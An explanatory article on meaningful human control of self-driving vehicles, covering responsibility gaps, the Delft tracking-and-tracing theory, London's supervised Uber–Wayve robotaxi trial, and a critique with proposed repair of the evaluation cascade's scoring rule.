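# Testing Meaningful Human Control in Self-Driving Vehicle Pilots

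## What is meaningful human control of an automated vehicle?

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for automated systems, which are machines that carry out a task without a person directing every step. The standard has two conditions, and a system can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, which include their values, goals, plans and intentions. *Tracing* requires that the behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

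The expression comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand that people, not algorithms, make decisions about lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the theory behind the two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They chose automated driving as their first example outside the military because, they argued, road accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

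### What the human must do at each level

How much a person has to do in an automated vehicle depends on its level of automation. The usual scale is J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a vehicle that can drive itself wherever a human could). At level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the human still counts as the driver and must watch the road and the system throughout, stepping in whenever something goes wrong, even without a warning. At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. A level 4 system brings the vehicle to a safe state on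 its own if it fails or reaches the edge of its domain. The term "automated driving system" properly covers only levels 3 to 5.

Writers on meaningful human control sometimes blur the distinctions between levels of automation. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, calls level 3 "supervised autonomy", although the duty to supervise ends at level 3. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, at one point extend the term "automated driving system" to levels 1 and 2. The difference matters for blame, because a level 2 driver who reads a message has neglected a duty, while a level 3 user who does the same has not, unless a takeover request goes unanswered. A company testing a level 4 system on the road may also put a safety driver on board, who does have to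 supervise.

### Responsibility gaps

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensing system failed, and the human operator on board did not prevent the crash. Prosecutors later charged the operator, reasoning that she was in control because the car would have responded if she had acted. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) find this too simple. Uber had decided to test features on public roads before they were safe, to speed up their development, and Arizona's authorities had made the tests possible because they wanted to attract technology companies. The case against the operator did not address either decision, though both helped put the car on the road.

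Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it, or when nobody was in a position to prevent it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that blame presupposes that a person could foresee and control what happened, and that a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour undermines both conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the problem is older and broader. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps without learning machines, because many people each contribute a little to an outcome that none of them chose. They also distinguish four gaps, each for a different form of responsibility.

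A *culpability gap* arises when people have acted wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse. A car may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, one firm for the digital systems and another for the machine learning, data from other drivers, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body. Together they may cause an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. Victims are then less likely to be compensated, and each party has less incentive to be careful.

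A *moral accountability gap* arises when people who work with a complex or opaque system can no longer explain to one another why it did what it did, or what their own part in it was. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a *public accountability gap* when the people who owe the explanation hold public office. Such a gap would arise if officials allowed test vehicles on their roads and then could not explain to citizens how the software makes its decisions, perhaps because a private supplier keeps that secret.

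The *active responsibility gap* concerns the prevention of future harm. It exists when the people who design, operate or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to do it. This gap can exist even when nothing goes wrong, so a pilot could look for it without waiting for a crash.

### Are the gaps real, and are they new?

Some philosophers think this worry is misplaced. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, write about military robots, but much of their argument uses examples from roads. They deny that a machine's partial competence absolves the people who deploy it. Letting a learner driver drive without guidance is negligent, even though the learner is partly competent.

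Where they do find a gap, they regard it as familiar and sometimes acceptable. They give the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability legally or morally required after weighing the costs of construction against the costs of failure and considering who bears them. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If it falls because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses under once-in-300-years rainfall, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build for it.

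Simpson and Müller set the tolerance level for robots by two requirements. The risk to bystanders must be lower than it would be without the robots, and it must be as low as technology allows. Reducing total deaths is not enough. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. Halving everyone's risk would reduce that to 20. Another policy would cut the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raise it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Although this would reduce expected deaths to 11, it is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others. Pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to take part in a road pilot, and by this reasoning a vehicle that protected its passengers at their expense would fail the requirements even if total deaths fell.

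Tigard (2020) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. The dispute continues. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that such gaps exist and are sometimes welcome.

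Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what is in dispute. Bridges have settled standards of reasonable care, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what anyone should have foreseen when a system's behaviour emerges from learning and from the contributions of many firms. They also fear that "as low as technologically feasible" sounds like a matter for engineers, who may honestly believe that they did enough when a well-informed public would disagree. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on professional opinion for this reason.

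The charge of technocracy is only partly fair, since Simpson and Müller treat the tolerance level as a moral judgement and give public authorities the duty to regulate. Much of the remaining disagreement between the two pairs is over the practical question of whether anyone can set a tolerance level for a driving system in advance and check that the system keeps to it. A single crash will often not show whether the system is within that level. Simpson and Müller compare this to a malaria drug that ought to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient is no evidence either way, and only figures for the whole population of users can show whether the drug is within its limit.

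### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their two conditions from a theory of ordinary human responsibility. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the kind of control people need to be responsible for their actions, even if earlier causes fully explain those actions, and called it guidance control. The mental process behind an action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of situations a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger but cannot leave the house lacks this kind of control. The process must also be the person's own, which means that they have taken responsibility for it. Victims of brainwashing have not taken responsibility for the process behind their actions, but people who settle an important matter by tossing a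 coin have, because they know that they chose a random method and they cannot blame the coin.

Tracking extends the demand for responsiveness from a single mind to a combination of people and machines. To make this demand more exact, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which considers what would happen if the facts were different. For a car that must notice pedestrians, this gives two conditions: if a pedestrian were in the road, the system would register one, and if no pedestrian were there, it would not. A run of correct results does not establish that a system meets such conditions. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In 2016 the driver of a car in automated mode died because the system mistook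 a large white truck for part of the sky.

Tracking requires the vehicle to get the facts right and to do what the relevant people have reason to want in light of those facts, changing its behavior when the reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons these are, provided that they are human. For driving, they suggest that a system should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, should sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, and may disregard an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. People who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular vehicle meets it, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. A system that responds faithfully to bad reasons may also be under meaningful human control while doing wrong.

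Tracing is familiar from drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink, knowing that she would drive. With an automated system, responsibility can trace back to several people, including designers, programmers and operators. At least one of them must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately direct moral reactions at them for what the system does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how these requirements become split between people in the case of cars. Managers and designers have the technical capacity to avoid accidents but not the moral motivation, while drivers have the motivation but not the skills.

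### In the loop, but not in control

A person can sit in the vehicle, have working pedals and still lack meaningful control. Engineers and lawyers often say that a human is "in the loop" when a process needs some human action to run or when a human can stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the extreme case of an operator whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator's action affects what happens, but the operator has neither the information nor the options to steer the outcome. Level 2 driving raises a milder form of the problem because it requires people to monitor a machine for long periods. Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that humans are notably poor at this.

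Making someone legally liable does not ensure that they had meaningful control. Under strict liability, a person may have to pay for damage because of a fairly simple causal link, even without knowledge or intent. Criminal law usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, but a statute can name the driver as the responsible party whether or not the driver has these. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who takes the blame for something they could not control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision.

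On the Delft account, a vehicle can be under meaningful human control with nobody in the driver's seat, and having someone there does not guarantee control. Under the Geneva and Vienna conventions on road traffic, of 1949 and 1968, control means one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. The Delft account also allows control by people far from the vehicle, even months before a journey begins, if the vehicle reliably responds to their reasons and they understand the consequences of their actions. Changing the road can help as much as changing the vehicle. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane where it never meets one.

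### Is the concept too vague to use?

This account is open to criticism for its breadth. Calvert, a traffic engineer at Delft, reports that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote an early primer on meaningful human control for weapons, criticised the continued use of the concept while there was no consensus on it and no concrete way to apply it. Calvert largely agrees, and adds that the interpretations that have appeared since then have diverged more than they have converged.

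Calvert's remedy is a set of nine operational principles, drawn from the literature on weapons, driving and health care and from neighbouring ideas such as certification. Two of the nine are tracking and tracing themselves. Another separates "distal" people, such as regulators, designers and society at large, who shape a system from a distance and over a long time, from "proximal" ones, such as the driver. Beyond these, developers should:

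- treat the vehicle, its users and the institutions that govern it as one system;
- apply the standard when they evaluate a system as well as when they design it;
- plan for updating, both through deliberate changes by manufacturers or regulators and through what drivers and learning software pick up from experience;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear who does what when human and machine share control;
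- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe.

This answers about half of the complaint. An engineer with Calvert's list knows which people and connections to examine, which is more than the 2018 definitions offered. But the list contains no threshold. Calvert also admits that tracking is the harder condition to capture, because developers would have to define and validate the relevant human reasons separately for each system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory does not extend to determining what degree of control makes a person a suitable bearer of responsibility. Whoever runs a pilot would have to set that degree beforehand and justify it.

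Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on the largest attempt so far to apply the theory of meaningful human control to automated driving, a project at Delft that ran from 2017 to 2021 with engineers, philosophers and psychologists. The project produced a proximity scale, which orders people's reasons by how directly those reasons bear on the vehicle's behaviour, and an evaluation cascade, which scores people on tracing. The team applied the framework mostly in desk research and simulations. Covid-19 stopped a planned large simulator study, so they instead ran two studies with one participant each, meant to validate the experimental design. They write that feedback from real-world pilots and field tests was limited. They also did not specifically address the framework's institutional embedding, and took European vehicle approval procedures and legal conditions as given. Their list of remaining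 work includes pilot projects, field trials, and research into institutions, policy and governance.

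## Has any road pilot tested the framework?

The Delft project ended with road pilots still to be done. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, later turned the theory into a planning tool for car manufacturers, road authorities and regulators, but the tool is a desk exercise and they report no road trial of it. A smaller or unpublished trial may have used tracking and tracing as its pass criteria, though neither group of researchers mentions one.

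Companies have also put automated vehicles on public roads for their own purposes. One such service opened in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. The reported terms of its approval require the driver and limit the number of cars and the length of the trial, but they include no test of tracking or tracing.

### The framework on paper

Calvert and George wrote the white paper at Delft with Stig Johnsen of SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that published it in March 2023 and last edited it in April 2025. They divide a traffic system into three layers: humans, vehicles and infrastructure. Each layer contains reasons and "system control components", the people or equipment that put those reasons into effect.

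In the human layer, the reasons range from society's values and norms, through plans, to the immediate intentions of a driver or passenger. Its control components range from designers and policymakers, through law enforcement, to the people in the car. The vehicle layer includes legislation, the operational design domain and the limits programmers set, and the driving software that must respect them. The infrastructure layer includes road design, markings, signals and the traffic management centres that can communicate with vehicles.

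One of the framework's examples shows how a reason is supposed to pass between layers. If a model's sensors work poorly in low light, driving at dusk conflicts with the reason "do not harm people". The manufacturer can write that reason into the vehicle layer by restricting the operational design domain to sufficient daylight, and a legislature can support this by banning use outside the domain. The manufacturer can also issue an update that lowers the top speed and lengthens the following distance. Tracking concerns this path from human reasons to the vehicle's behaviour. Tracing concerns the people who must make sure that the reason is built in correctly and that the vehicle keeps to it.

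In another example, a vehicle is stuck behind double-parked cars and can pass them only by crossing a solid line, which its safety settings forbid. Someone at a traffic management centre assesses the situation and permits that one manoeuvre. The person in control is outside the vehicle, and the vehicle puts another reason ahead of the traffic rule only after a human has decided that it should.

Calvert and colleagues add a second diagram to show how updating changes control over time. Calvert later made updating one of his nine principles. After a near miss, designers can change the software on their own initiative, or a public outcry can lead a regulator to make them change it. A refresher course for drivers is also a kind of update.

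To use the framework, governments would bring together manufacturers, drivers' organisations and other groups for what the white paper calls a "substitution exercise". The participants replace the general labels in the diagrams with the actual reasons, laws, design domains and people in their own traffic system, now and some years ahead. They then draw the lines of tracking and tracing and look for breaks, such as a reason that appears in no policy document, or one that appears in the law but not in a control system. They also work through what-if scenarios, asking in each who would be morally responsible. Authorities could later require manufacturers and road authorities to report on human control in an action plan, which investigators could consult after an incident.

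Such an exercise costs little and can expose a missing link before any vehicle moves. Calvert and colleagues call it only an essential first step, and they accept that it may be impossible to find and solve every gap through theory alone. But they also word the tracing condition too loosely. They require a person who directly or indirectly oversees the vehicle and is responsible for it, and suggest that this could be the passenger, a control centre employee or a programmer. The original condition also covers what that person understands. A group using the looser wording could write "licensed driver" in the box without asking whether the driver knows when the software is likely to fail.

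They also write that many initiatives by manufacturers and regulators already comply with the principles of meaningful human control "in principle", but they do not support this by assessing any particular initiative. A desk exercise can establish what a manufacturer meant the vehicle to do, but checking whether the vehicle does it requires observing its behaviour on the road.

### The London service

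On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began offering paid rides in London in cars that run Wayve's self-driving software. According to Wayve (2026), customers who request one of three ordinary categories of Uber ride may be matched with one of these cars, an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E, at no extra cost. Before it arrives, they can accept it or switch to a conventional car. At launch, the service covered all of London except the airports.

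Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the chair of the elected London Assembly's transport committee in *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, reported that the companies spoke only of a "small number" of cars. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the cars still carried licensed drivers.

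*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law requires a driver because the cars operate under private-hire licences. Highways Magazine quotes the condition that a trained driver must "oversee the trip and provide support or take over driving if needed". Uber calls this "supervised autonomous", which is not an SAE level. Since the driver has to monitor the whole journey, the job is more like that of a safety driver or a level 2 driver than that of a level 3 user. Anyone judging a London driver's conduct after a crash would need to settle which description applies.

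Several other parties are involved in each trip. According to Nordqvist (2026), *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, Uber supplies the app, customers, payments and matching, Wayve supplies the automated driver, and Ford supplies the vehicle. Passengers can start the trip and see the planned path on an in-car screen, but on this description they have little say in how the car drives. They would be weak candidates for the person to whom responsibility is traced, even though the white paper allows for a passenger in that role.

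The companies can learn mostly commercial things from the service. Nordqvist lists whether customers accept an automated match, how they use the in-car controls, and whether the cars complete enough reliable trips to fit into Uber's network. The main figure that the companies released at launch measures demand. More than 140,000 Londoners had set a preference in the app to improve their chances of getting a Wayve car. It is unclear whether Wayve, Uber or TfL will publish how often drivers take over, or how many near misses and crashes occur.

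Acceptance figures from this service will also need careful reading, because people who asked for a Wayve car are probably keener on the technology than Londoners in general. Nordqvist also reports a June YouGov survey of 1,053 London adults, in which 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. Respondents' most common concern was how the vehicles would handle unexpected situations or emergencies.

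Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, welcomed the licences in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments* and said that the immediate value of the supervised stage is the safety evidence it can generate. He also warned against assuming that technology tested elsewhere is ready for London. Both points are reasonable, but the evidence will be valuable to outsiders only if someone collects it in a usable form and shares it with them.

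### Comparison with other deployments

Companies besides Wayve and Uber were also active in London. According to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London*, several trials of self-driving passenger vehicles were under way there in 2026, and operators aimed to open commercial services by the end of the year.

Trials without passengers come under a government code of practice, which Simon Connick of the Department for Transport described to the Assembly in *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (2026). Under the code, a company should have a competent, licensed person who is always "ready, able, and willing to take control", and should train that person. It should also maintain a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the trial is acceptably safe), record data, and support the sharing of safety-relevant information. The code is not legally binding, but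 Connick notes that compliance may count in legal proceedings.

This partly meets the tracing condition, because a person who is ready, able and willing has the opportunity to act and some of the skill. But under the code as Connick describes it, a company need not show that the person understands the system's weaknesses or accepts responsibility for what the system does. A company could meet every expectation in his list without testing that part of the tracing condition.

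Driverless services already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. In the United States alone, they provide hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, according to Highways Magazine. None had launched in Europe as of October 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), but companies had large plans. Nordqvist mentions a plan by Uber and the Chinese company Pony.ai for more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, without a timetable. *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that Thomas Ableman, a former TfL director, advised London to look to Oslo's approach.

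Driverless services would be the hardest test of the Delft theory, because only people outside the car could exercise control. Public debate about these services has focused on safety rather than control. Operators cite studies and assessments from American cities as evidence that their vehicles are safe. Jeff Tumlin, who directed San Francisco's transport agency when driverless services arrived there, questioned those claims before the London committee. The committee doubted that the American results would apply to London's roads.

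The table applies the framework's questions to the Wayve and Uber service, London trials without passengers, and the driverless services abroad. The last two rows each cover several operators, so they list only what those operators have in common.

| Deployment | Whose reasons should the vehicle respond to? | Who could intervene? | What did that person understand? | What was recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
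| Wayve and Uber, London: up to 15 cars, paying passengers | Passengers, other road users and the city; how the car should rank their reasons is unknown | Licensed driver in the car | Driver has training; its content and the driver's grasp of the software's limits are unknown | Demand figures are public; records of takeovers and near misses are unknown |
| Trials without passengers, London: fleet sizes unknown | Other road users and the city; ranking unknown | Under the code, a licensed person ready to take control | The code expects training; that person's actual understanding is unknown | The code expects data recording; what the companies have shared is unknown |
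| Driverless services in American and Chinese cities: fleet sizes vary | Passengers, other road users and each city; ranking unknown | Nobody in the driver's seat; remote roles vary by operator | Unknown | Operators cite American safety studies; whether anyone records what remote staff understood is unknown |

Licensing rules and company announcements usually identify who could intervene, so that column is easy to fill in. Tracing depends on what that person understood, which these sources cover much less.

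The column on reasons is also incomplete, although London has plenty of material for it. The Assembly's committee examined driverless services against the Mayor's Transport Strategy, asking about road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and access for emergency services. This comes close to the first step of the substitution exercise, in which participants look for human reasons in policy documents. The committee heard of vehicles hesitating or making unexpected manoeuvres, and of poorly coordinated dealings with emergency services. It also noted that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible. In each case, a vehicle or a service may fail to respond to somebody's reasons.

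A list of policy aims still does not establish what a car should do when two of them conflict, and outsiders cannot easily see how the aims would enter Wayve's software. The white paper's daylight example works only if a designer can write a reason down as a limit. According to Nordqvist, Wayve says that its software learns to drive in general, without engineers writing separate rules for each street. The company may also impose fixed limits, but where the car's behaviour is learned, nobody can look up a line of code to confirm that it gives way to buses. Testers would have to watch it near buses in enough different circumstances to learn whether its behaviour changes when it should. The need for such observation is the best argument for going beyond the desk exercise.

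### Why a launch or a technical test does not settle the question

A commercial launch, a technical test and a pilot of a control framework could all use the same cars on the same streets, but each would have different criteria for success. Suppose a supervised car in London is about to stop at a passenger's door, where it will hold up a bus. The driver takes over and drops the passenger off on the next side street.

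Uber would count the trip as complete, though it might want to know whether the passenger minded the walk and whether enough trips end this way to make the service unreliable. An engineer would log a takeover and ask whether the software had been about to do anything dangerous. If the spot was safe, the engineer might conclude that the takeover was unnecessary and leave the software unchanged.

The passenger wanted to reach the door, while the city and the people on the bus wanted the road clear. The software's behaviour matched the passenger's reason, but the driver acted on the city's. Whether tracking failed depends on which reason should have prevailed, which someone would have to have decided before the trip. To assess tracing, a researcher would ask whether the driver had expected the car to stop there and knew it was their job to intervene. The researcher would also ask whether anyone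 at Wayve or Uber had the authority to change the car's behaviour and saw that as their responsibility.

A trip with no takeover shows little about whether the driver was paying attention, though both the business and the engineer would probably count it as a success. Crash figures from a supervised service have a similar limitation. They measure how the car and driver perform together, so they don't show how the car would perform without the driver. A good record could reflect capable software, alert drivers who corrected its mistakes, or both.

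A car can also do well on safety but badly on human control, or the reverse. One car might rarely crash even though nobody in the companies could explain its decisions or felt answerable for them. Another might have a worse record even though several people understood its faults and had the power to correct them. A regulator has good reason to care more about the first car's low crash rate than about the second car's clear lines of responsibility. Proponents of meaningful human control usually argue that a public authority should want both, and it cannot establish both from a crash rate alone.

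A company or city could add a study of control to an existing service. In London, for example, licensed drivers sit in the cars and the approval lasts a year. Researchers would need the companies' cooperation, a written statement of whose reasons should prevail in common conflicts, and access to both the drivers and the vehicle data. They would also need to start while the service is running, because a driver's account of what they understood at the moment of a takeover is most useful if collected soon afterwards. Engineers can still reread the vehicle logs years later.

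## How can a pilot measure whether responsibility traces to a capable person?

A researcher who joined the London trial would need to record what each driver and engineer understood, and whether they accepted responsibility for the car's behaviour. The Delft project's tool for this is the evaluation cascade, a table for scoring the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call it a "compressed concept version" that policymakers and engineers can expand to suit their needs. A pilot could keep the table's four headings but would need to change the rule for combining the scores, because it can give a high result when nobody meets the tracing condition.

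### How the cascade works

Raters score each person on four aspects, using a six-point scale with 5 at the top:

- A: exertion of operational control, meaning the steering, braking and accelerating;
- B: involvement of a human;
- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system;
- D: that person's awareness of their moral responsibility for it.

A and B are preconditions, while C and D are the two halves of the tracing condition itself.

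For each aspect k, the raters take the highest score that anyone achieves, m_k. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue that one person who performs an aspect perfectly may already guarantee control. The raters then work through the aspects in order, keeping the lowest score so far. They start with c_A = m_A, and at each later step they calculate c_k = min(c_(k-1), m_k). The final score, c_D, is the lowest of the four m values whatever the order of the aspects, but working through them in order shows where the score first drops.

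The published example is a dual-mode vehicle, which a person can either drive or hand over to the automated system. Its aspect scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the running score goes from 5 to 4 to 2 and stays there, for a final score of 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues conclude that establishing who operates a vehicle is relatively easy, and that the difficulty for designers lies in what people understand about the system and their own role.

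The rule takes the highest score among the *human* agents, but in this example the 5 and the 4 belong to the automated driving system. Counting the system makes sense for aspect A if that aspect only measures whether anyone or anything is operating the vehicle. If only humans counted, every driverless car would score 0, however well its makers understood it. The 4 for human involvement is harder to explain, unless the raters were thinking of the people who designed the system. The final score would be 2 either way, but the choice could change the result in another case, so the people running a pilot should decide beforehand who or what can receive a score on each aspect.

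### When two people each have half of what tracing requires

A hypothetical pilot involves two people, a safety driver and an engineer. The driver can take the wheel at any moment and accepts responsibility for what the car does, but she has little idea when the software is likely to fail. The engineer knows exactly when it is likely to fail, but he considers the driver responsible for the car's behaviour on the road.

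| | A | B | C | D | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Engineer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest score for each aspect | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

This pilot scores 4 out of 5 on the cascade because the rule combines the engineer's knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility, though neither person scores above 2 on every aspect.

This can happen with any set of scores. Write s_ik for person i's score on aspect k. The cascade computes min_k max_i s_ik, the lowest of the best scores. Looking for the best all-round individual means computing max_i min_k s_ik instead. A person's lowest score can never exceed their score on any one aspect, which in turn can never exceed the best score on that aspect. It follows that

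max_i min_k s_ik ≤ min_k max_i s_ik.

The two sides are equal only if one person reaches the cascade's final score on all four aspects. Otherwise, the cascade gives the higher score.

However, tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) states this explicitly, and later accounts, including *Meaningful human control* (2021) and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), keep the wording "at least one" human.

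Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not discuss what raters should do when the two halves lie with different people. They credit the table to an earlier study of crashes, *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), but the published version does not contain it. The table more likely comes from *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which suggests a way to put the standard into practice and gives four examples.

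In their crash study, Calvert and colleagues assessed tracing separately for each group of people and found the same split as in the invented pilot. They examined a Tesla that hit a crossing trailer in Florida in 2016, the Uber crash in Tempe, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. They argued that the drivers should have known they might be held responsible, but doubted that the drivers properly appreciated what the system could do or how fast they themselves could react. The reverse was true of the designers. The manufacturers warned that a driver must monitor the car, so they evidently knew its limits, but many companies had used such disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral repercussions.

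Calvert and colleagues concluded that neither group met the tracing condition. If they had entered the same judgements into the cascade, they could have taken a high score for C from the designers and one for D from the drivers, and the vehicles might have passed.

Their evidence was thin, though. They did not know the details of the vehicles' design, or the driver's state in two of the three crashes. They inferred what the drivers understood largely from their failure to react in time, and what the designers felt from company disclaimers. But a legal department can disclaim responsibility for crashes even if the engineers feel responsible. A pilot should be able to do better, because researchers can test and question the drivers and designers directly.

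Teamwork does not justify the cascade's rule, because the engineer's knowledge cannot help the safety driver when the car drifts towards a cyclist unless it has reached her. She does not need to understand the software in depth if the engineer tells her every morning where the car is likely to go wrong, but then her own score for C should rise, since she knows what she needs to know.

Requiring one person to do well on all four aspects would be too strict, however. An engineer in an office will always score low on operational control, and the Delft theory lets such a person be in control of a driverless car. One repair is to take the score for A from whoever or whatever operates the vehicle, but to take B, C and D from the same person:

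final score = min(m_A, max_i min(s_iB, s_iC, s_iD)).

In the invented pilot, the driver's and the engineer's lowest scores on B, C and D are both 2, so the repaired rule gives 2. It gives 4 for a driverless car whose software scores 5 on A and whose safety manager scores 4 on B, C and D.

A pilot could report both scores. If the cascade score were 4 and the repaired score were 2, the company could conclude that it already has the knowledge and the sense of responsibility it needs, but in different people. It could then teach the driver what the engineer knows. If that raised her score for C from 2 to 4, the repaired score would also be 4.

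### Three cases judged in words

Calvert later returned to the subject with two other co-authors, Johnsen and George. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (2023), they assess three cases from practice qualitatively, without using the cascade or giving scores.

The first case began in late 2020, when a Tesla software change let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said that only passengers should play, but nothing stopped drivers from playing when they were supposed to be supervising the car in automated mode. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars in late 2021, and within about a week Tesla had locked the games whenever the car was in motion. Mercedes-Benz found a similar fault in some of its cars, reported it to the regulator and recalled the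 cars. Calvert and colleagues judge that both changes improved tracing by helping drivers do their assigned task, but that the larger problem of inattention during monitoring remains.

The second case is driver training. Calvert and colleagues find that drivers may not realise they have to act even when the car does not ask them to, and may not know how long they would need to re-engage after a distraction. Many also have only a superficial idea of what the system can do. In their view, these gaps in knowledge together are a serious failure of tracing, which a vehicle manual does not fix. They suggest a short course and a mock exam for people who buy such a car, and they welcome a General Motors patent application for a system that would train drivers as they drive.

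The third case is vehicles that learn, for which Calvert and colleagues turn to tracking. They argue that engineers give such systems narrow technical goals, such as a minimum accuracy in detecting objects, and that a system can meet its goal while doing something no human wanted. They cite cars that misidentified a crossing truck or an approaching tunnel. They propose connecting the goals of the separate parts to human reasons, so that those reasons guide the system from perception to manoeuvre.

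These verdicts are sensible but hard to compare. A reader can tell that locking the games improved tracing, but not whether it did so more than a training course would, or whether either would be enough. If raters had to give scores, they would at least have to commit to a definite judgment.

In the video game case, locking the screen made drivers more likely to be watching the road when they needed to intervene, but it did not teach them anything or make them feel more responsible. The cascade could easily miss this change, because a rater who scored "the driver" in general might give the same 4 for C before and after the update. It would be better to score a driver in a particular situation, such as forty minutes into an uneventful trip.

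*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented case to show how much the situation matters. Three trucks drive in a platoon, in which the second and third automatically follow the first at a short distance. The leading driver expects the system to change lanes before some roadworks, realises late that it may not, and swerves. The swerve is too sharp for the trucks behind to copy, so they prompt their drivers to take over. At 20 metres per second and with about 30 metres to go, the driver of the second truck has 1.5 seconds, which is not enough, and both following trucks crash into the roadworks.

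Calvert and colleagues go through the people involved one by one. The leading driver misjudged what the system would do. The following drivers were monitoring as they should but could not respond in time. The designers had built the system for conditions that the trucks had left. Calvert and colleagues point out that nobody met the tracing condition even before the crash, when everything still seemed to be going well. A pilot that scored these drivers only on an ordinary stretch of motorway would have missed this problem.

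### What evidence should support each score?

In Calvert and colleagues' platoon study, tracing requires four things of a driver: the ability to perform the task, knowledge of the system, knowledge of moral standards, and awareness of one's own role. The first two belong under C and the last two under D. Separating the four helps in choosing evidence, because a written test can measure knowledge of the system but provides little evidence of whether someone can act on it.

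| Aspect | Evidence a pilot could collect | Reason to lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | Vehicle logs; observed interventions | It is unclear who or what was operating the vehicle |
| B: human involvement | Signed role descriptions; drills in which staff use their authority | The person has a title but no power to stop or change anything |
| C: understanding and use | Knowledge tests; planted errors on a test track | The person passes the written test but misses the errors |
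| D: moral responsibility | Separate interviews with drivers, engineers and managers | People name one another as responsible |

A knowledge test could centre on the three weaknesses from the training case. A more thorough version would use recordings from the pilot's routes. The examiner would stop each clip just before the car acts, ask the driver what it will do next, and compare the answer with what the car did. Some clips should show the car making a mistake without any warning, because predicting its mistakes is more useful than predicting its good behaviour.

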